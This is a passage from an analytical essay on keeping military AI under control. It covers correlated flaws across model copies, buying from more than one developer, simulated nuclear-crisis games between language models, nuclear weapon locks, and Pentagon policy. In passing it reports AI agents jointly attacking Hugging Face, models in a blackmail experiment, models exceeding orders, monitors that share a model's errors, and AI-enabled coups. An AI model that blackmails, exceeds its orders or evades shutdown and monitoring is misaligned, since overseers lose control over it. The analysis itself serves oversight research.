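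The calculation may also overstate the AI's risk, because copies in different places receive different information and a shared flaw might not affect them all. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board (58 percent) joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the flaw made 58 of the 100 copies go rogue whenever it took effect, and each copy's overall risk stayed at 1 percent, expected harm would be 58. The AI would then have to be about five times safer than officers who sometimes conspire.

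An 8.5-fold reduction means a failure rate of about 0.12 percent. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 2,600 trials without a failure. Each trial would have to represent a year of service, but most simulations cover a few hours.

### Finding a flaw once and repairing every copy

When engineers find a flaw in one copy of a model, they know that every copy has it and can send the same repair to all of them, whereas superiors who discover that a colonel is disloyal still have to investigate the other officers one by one.

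How much this helps depends on whether the copies fail at the same moment. Suppose a rare situation triggers the flaw, one of the 100 copies encounters it each day, and operators need two days after the first failure to disable the rest. About three copies would go rogue, and by the square rule the harm would be 9 instead of 10,000. But if the trigger were a calendar date, or a signal an enemy could broadcast, all 100 copies might go rogue together, and the first failure would give no warning.

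The Patriot batteries show that a warning can reach every unit without preventing the next failure. After the Tornado was lost, Scharre writes, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so they would not fire automatically. This did not fix the problem of false missile tracks, and by his account a crew that saw one on April 2 took its battery off standby. The faulty identification system is a worse example, because the Army had years of warnings from exercises and still hadn't repaired it when the war began. Scharre reports that the Army has since corrected the problems behind both shootdowns.

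A repair sent to every copy can also make the copies fail together. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but many of the crashed machines couldn't receive the correction, so staff had to fix them by hand. An armed force could send each update to a few units first, but the others would then keep the old flaw for longer.

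Identical copies can also make good judgement more consistent. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he thought a real first strike would involve more than five missiles. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre uses this to argue for keeping a person in the decision, but it also shows how much depended on who was working that night. Copies of a model that had shown the same scepticism in tests could have covered every shift, but if the model had treated the alarm as real, no shift would have caught the error.

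### Buying from two developers

CNAS warns that if one model dominates national security work, misalignment in it could become "a single point of failure". Its proposal to buy from at least two developers would make the 100-unit force safer. Suppose that 50 units run one model and 50 run another, and that each model has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that turns all its copies rogue. Let r be the chance that the second model fails if the first does. Expected harm is then

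50 × (1 + r).

If the flaws are independent, r is 1 percent and expected harm is about 50, half the figure for one model. If r is 50 percent, expected harm is 75. If the two models always fail together, adding the second supplier does not reduce expected harm. Ten models with independent flaws would bring expected harm down to about 11, slightly less than for the officers who sometimes conspire. However, an armed force would struggle to find ten good models that have little in common.

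Even two models that fail independently may be hard to find. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. On a Stanford leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have produced agreement a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly more options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

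More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for an armed force, which will want the two best models available. On the Stanford leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5. On the second leaderboard, the figures were about 7 points for a shared developer and 1 for accuracy, so changing supplier may help more in some cases than in others, and it doesn't guarantee different errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

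Shared errors also make models worse at checking each other. CNAS says the checking model has to be independent of the model it checks and about as capable. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another, the grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated more accurate ones. A military monitor like this might approve a wrong target because it had misread the same image, or raise an alarm when a more accurate model had identified the target correctly.

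Adding more models helps less than one might expect because their judgments are not independent. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had up to 20 firms each choose a model at random to rank applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. Some of the applicants without interviews were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of this agreement was error.

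These figures may not apply directly to misalignment. Some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer that people would often choose too, and developers have since replaced many of the models. Most importantly, two models can make the same factual mistakes without sharing a wrong goal. CNAS notes that developers use different alignment techniques, which might make their models go wrong in different ways. But in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, models from several companies showed the same bad tendency.

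Even if two models had completely independent flaws, buying both could be a mistake when only some of the units are needed to cause a catastrophe. Suppose any 50 of the 100 units could seize the capital. The chance that enough units go rogue is 1 percent with one model and 1.99 percent with two, because either model's failure would be enough. Davidson thinks 10 percent of a country's military AI might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. A second supplier therefore protects against a coup only if its systems would resist the other supplier's, or if people still could.

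### Different behaviour in a simulated nuclear crisis

Models that make the same mistakes on exam questions can still behave very differently in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action in secret, so they could bluff. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

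| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons | Concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 0 |

Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but went further once nuclear weapons were involved. Gemini was erratic and was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its opponents learned to ignore its threats. A government advised by all three would have received very different recommendations, and a second supplier is meant to provide that variety.

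GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline, compared with 17 percent of the others. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, which the simulation's random accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios containing them. But if a deadline can cause this change, it could affect every copy of a model on the same day. If an armed force's planning staffs all used GPT-5.2, they might all recommend escalation as soon as an enemy issued an ultimatum.

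A different model might not have predicted this. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack. In one of them, Gemini noted that the habit might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make another threat. A monitor that judges a model by its past behaviour could make the same mistake.

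The three models differed in other ways, but none of them ever made a concession. Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model took any of them in about 650 choices. The mildest action they chose was returning to the starting position, which they did 45 times. Even when they were losing, they only reduced the level of violence. Payne suggests that training may make it easier for models to learn to escalate than to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

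The game itself is another possible explanation. Only AI models played it, so nobody knows whether human players would have conceded more often. The sample is also small, at 21 games. Still, if the refusal to concede carries over to real advice, a government that consulted all three models might get three different plans for winning and no proposal for a compromise. It could take their agreement as confirmation that compromise was a bad idea, when the models might share a bias against it. Disagreement between models gives commanders a reason to investigate, but agreement is weak evidence that the models are right. A staff that used several models in a crisis could guard against this by having an officer write the case for a concession before anyone saw the models' advice.

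## Whether armed forces would use these means of control

Safeguards like this one help only if armed forces use them. Byrnes raises a similar objection in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He thinks that even if there were an easy technical way to control AI, a catastrophic AI takeover would still be likely, because some people wouldn't apply it. He expects some people who badly want a result, such as victory in a war, to decide that the best way to get it is to build an AI that wants it just as badly. Others think a catastrophe is impossible, or trust a safeguard that doesn't work. A few would build an uncontrolled AI just to see what happened.

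Byrnes's argument holds if even a few of the people who might build a powerful AI are like this. An army can at least set rules for what its units use and court-martial officers who break those rules. The greater danger is that the army's leaders will drop the controls themselves because they fear losing to an enemy.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Armed forces have faced this choice before, with nuclear weapons. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear warhead from arming until someone enters the right code, so a thief or rogue commander who has the weapon can't use it.

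In his Senate testimony, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) explained that such locks are controversial because of an "always/never dilemma". Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after a devastating attack, or an enemy might gain by striking first. They must also never go off without authorization. Measures that help with one requirement often hurt the other. If local commanders can fire on their own authority, a surprise attack on Washington won't disarm the country, but a commander may fire by mistake. A lock prevents that mistake but leaves the weapon useless if the code doesn't arrive.

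President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, since they might not have time to call Washington. President Kennedy wanted tighter control, and in June 1962, after members of Congress had pressed for locks, he ordered them for American weapons in Europe. Many officers disliked the locks because they feared being unable to fire. The Carnegie Endowment, in a history of nuclear command, notes that strict civilian control could make this problem worse, because the president might be dead or incapacitated before he could begin to manage a war.

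Adoption was slow. In 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that various short-range nuclear weapons still had no locks, although the technology existed.

Even where the Air Force installed locks, they may have provided little protection. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that from 1962 to 1977 the unlock code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros. According to IFLScience, Blair thought that Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, worried less about an unauthorised launch than about being able to launch quickly when ordered. *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (Nextgov, 2014) reported that the Air Force told Congress a code of eight zeros had never "been used to enable" a Minuteman. In a reply hosted by Princeton University, Blair cited a 1973 manual that instructed crews to keep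 the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions.

Neither side's evidence settles whether the code was all zeros. The Air Force may have meant only that no crew ever enabled a missile with that code, which would be true even if it was the real one. The manual isn't proof either, because a lock can be left at zeros when its combination is something else, as people do with bicycle locks. If Blair is right, the Air Force installed the locks and then defeated their purpose.

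Feaver told the senators that past reviews of nuclear control had found problems with procedures and people more often than with equipment. He also described a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give a unit more reason to find a way around them, perhaps without its superiors ever learning of it. An armed force that locks its drones will therefore need to check whether crews have taped the code to the controller. Unlike the Air Force of the 1970s, it can have the equipment automatically record every use of the code.

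### Locks on weapons that fire every day

Nuclear locks only have to hold until the president releases the codes. War on the Rocks warns that the danger of an unauthorised launch is greater after a first limited strike. An armed drone in a war is always in that position, because its operators want it ready to fire every day.

Jamming makes locks block many more legitimate shots. Suppose that a drone force needs to fire 10,000 times in a campaign, and that its locks wrongly block 1 percent of those shots but prevent one unauthorised strike. The force loses 100 legitimate shots, so the locks are worth having only if the unauthorised strike would do more harm than that loss. If jamming raises the share of blocked shots to 30 percent, the force loses 3,000. A commander might accept losing 100 shots to prevent an attack on his own troops, but he would probably remove the locks before accepting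 the loss of 3,000.

Armed forces have less reason to object to a lock on software updates that reach every drone than to a lock on firing, because they install such updates far less often than they fire, and a bad update could affect the whole fleet.

Pride is less of an obstacle to controls on AI than to controls on human commanders, because restricting a drone doesn't imply distrust of an officer. In the 1960s the Royal Navy opposed locks on its nuclear missiles partly because they implied that senior officers might defy their orders.

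### Speed as Pentagon policy

On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. One badly worded sentence in the strategy appears to count testing and certification among the policies that delay new technology.

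Anthropic, and probably OpenAI, took more than thirty days to detect breaches by their own models earlier in the year, so a model could be in military service before its developer knew what it had done in testing.

Hegseth ordered officials to measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The unclassified strategy includes no measure of how often a system exceeds its orders. A project leader who skipped a monitor to save a month could therefore look better in the monthly progress report.

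But parts of the strategy could make AI easier to control. Hegseth wants better battle simulations and modular systems, so that a unit can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. His purpose is speed, but units would also need to replace components quickly to roll an AI back to an earlier version, and testers could use the simulations to look for disobedience.

Hegseth has also cut the staff who check test results. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently assesses whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 he ordered it to shrink from 94 people to about 45, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The armed services run many tests themselves, so testing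 will continue, but fewer people from outside the services will check the results.

The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which include real-time monitoring. Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Some were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps towards following the principles. Still, it is much easier to design a monitor into a weapon than to add one later.

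The pressure for speed has grown since the strategy came out. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply drones and robots across the armed forces (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The team planning it aims to have a path to the command in place by October 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) says the team will design a buying process built around rapid testing and fielding, and can influence which tests come first. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported on December 2 that the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines. A team responsible for getting more drones into service has a conflict of interest when it helps decide how to test them. But a single command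 could also give every service's drones the same locks and logs, which would be hard to arrange service by service.

### Pressure in smaller wars

Countries already at war may feel more pressure than the United States does to field AI quickly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts may push states to field misaligned systems, because safety work takes time and delay is more dangerous during fighting. A government that has lost many of its officials may also give an AI system more authority and information than it would in peacetime. If the system misbehaves, outsiders may not notice, may not realize the AI is responsible, or may have no safe way to reach the system and shut it down.

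Kempkey and colleagues call this claim the most speculative of their paper's three main claims and don't try to quantify it. It applies only if smaller powers obtain highly capable AI, and the pressure to cut corners depends on safer systems being slower or weaker. They also give the opposite argument, that an army may become more cautious in war because an unpredictable weapon could lose it a battle.

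Some controls probably slow a system down more than others. A log takes little more than some storage. Checking the signature on a shutdown order, which helped most models in the ShutdownMod tests, should take very little time. A lock that needs a continuous radio signal is a much greater handicap when the enemy is jamming. A state under attack might therefore remove the locks but keep the logs and signature checks, which would help it investigate a disaster but not prevent one.

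### Rules that require control

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for a weapon to give its operators clear information about its status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

The directive is weaker than people often assume. It doesn't ban any autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision. Developers of an autonomous weapon must pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption, and cyber weapons are exempt. This is a large gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing cyber work. Maven also doesn't count as an autonomous weapon, because it advises officers. CSIS's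 *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right, which could partly close the second gap.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive by September 3 and yearly reviews after that. No new version appears to have been published by early December. Yearly reviews would help the rules keep up with AI, but each one would also be a chance to loosen the rules. Because the directive is department policy, the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive parts of it.

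CNAS points to three sections of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which the board can't waive because they are law. Section 1533 requires the Defense Department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Section 1535 creates a senior committee to develop policy for advanced AI. Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before acquiring them, including commercial models for classified networks. These sections mostly require agencies to prepare, and an agency could comply without putting a lock on any drone. The assessment framework isn't due until June 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

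The department's record of carrying out its own plans is discouraging. By April 2026, it had not finished 29 of the 64 steps in its responsible AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

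In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved much stricter rules in its draft of the next defence act. Liang reports that autonomous systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or shut them down, adequate monitoring data for their controllers, and records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The department would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft would also write the existing weapon reviews into law, which would put them beyond the board's authority, and ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Two Democrats proposed this language and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, so support for control is not limited to the opposition. But the House committee's version was vaguer and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate rules would become law. The rules would also rely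 on the operational testing office, whose budget was shrinking, to confirm that the systems worked against a real enemy.

The Pentagon has imposed some controls without waiting for Congress. Since September 8, its software teams have had to record which AI models and versions they use to write or test code, and a person has had to approve AI-made changes to functions that affect safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules also require that the department's authorities be able to audit approved AI services for proprietary software. So even a department that wants speed will accept record-keeping and human review where they don't slow the use of weapons.

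### What commanders stand to gain

Commanders have their own reasons to want AI that obeys, since a drone that attacks the wrong target wastes ammunition and may kill friendly soldiers. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on what armed forces can do with AI, which would give the advantage to those with reliable systems.

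This is probably the best reason to expect armed forces to use the controls, but it applies to some controls more than others. A commander wants a drone that attacks when he orders it to and stops when he tells it to. He has less reason to want a log that also records his own orders, or a lock that needs his superiors' approval. General Lavelle, for example, would have had little reason to want a complete record of his orders to his crews. Armed forces are therefore likely to adopt controls that make AI obey its commander before they adopt controls that make the commander answer to the government.

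Civilians had to push for the nuclear locks for the same reason. They will probably have to push again to get logs that a commander can't edit, or an update system that no general can use alone.

### Showing a rival that the controls are in use

A country might be more willing to keep its controls if it knew its rival had kept them too. Suppose two equally matched countries each value victory at 100. If only one drops its controls, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 percent because its weapons act faster. But each country that drops them creates a 1 percent chance of a disaster in which both countries lose 300 each, an expected loss of 3 for each. The table gives the expected result for the first country.

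| | Rival keeps controls | Rival drops controls |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps controls | 50 | 42 |
| Country drops controls | 52 | 44 |

The country gains 2 by dropping its controls, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop them and end up with 44 instead of 50. An agreement to keep the controls would benefit both, but each would want to cheat unless the other could detect the cheating.

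Whether countries keep the controls depends on how much the controls slow their forces. If dropping them raised a country's chance of winning by only 2 percentage points, each country would do better to keep them whatever its rival did, and neither would need an agreement. Making locks faster may therefore do as much as diplomacy to keep the controls in use.

Other governments have published principles on military AI, but these reveal little about what their forces do. NATO members agreed in 2021 that they should be able to disengage or deactivate an AI system that behaves in unintended ways. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China listed five characteristics of the lethal autonomous weapons it wanted to discuss, including indiscriminate effects, the ability to evolve beyond human expectations, and the impossibility of stopping the weapon. A weapon that people could switch off would therefore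 fall outside the definition, however else it behaved. War on the Rocks notes that nuclear states have moved back and forth between delegating authority to fire and holding it centrally, depending partly on how urgently they thought they might need to respond.

Outsiders can't easily check whether even the United States follows its own rules. When DefenseScoop (2023) repeatedly asked the Pentagon how it was carrying out reviews under the revised directive, the Pentagon didn't answer. Checking would be harder for foreign inspectors, who could record the digital fingerprint of a drone's control software, but the owner could install different software within minutes of their leaving. Counting missiles is much easier because nobody can replace a silo that quickly.

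CNAS suggests that cryptographic methods could let a developer prove claims about how it trained a model, and that the United States could use such proofs to reassure other countries. Adapting these methods to protect trade secrets is still difficult. The proofs would also only partly reassure a rival, because they would not show that the drone carrying the model has a working lock.

A government may also want to hide from its rival exactly how its controls work. If it proves that its drones stop firing when they lose contact, the rival learns that jamming will stop them from firing. Countries will find it easier to make promises that don't reveal a weakness or slow their forces down. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country was known to want AI to control that decision, and the agreement included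 no way to check compliance.
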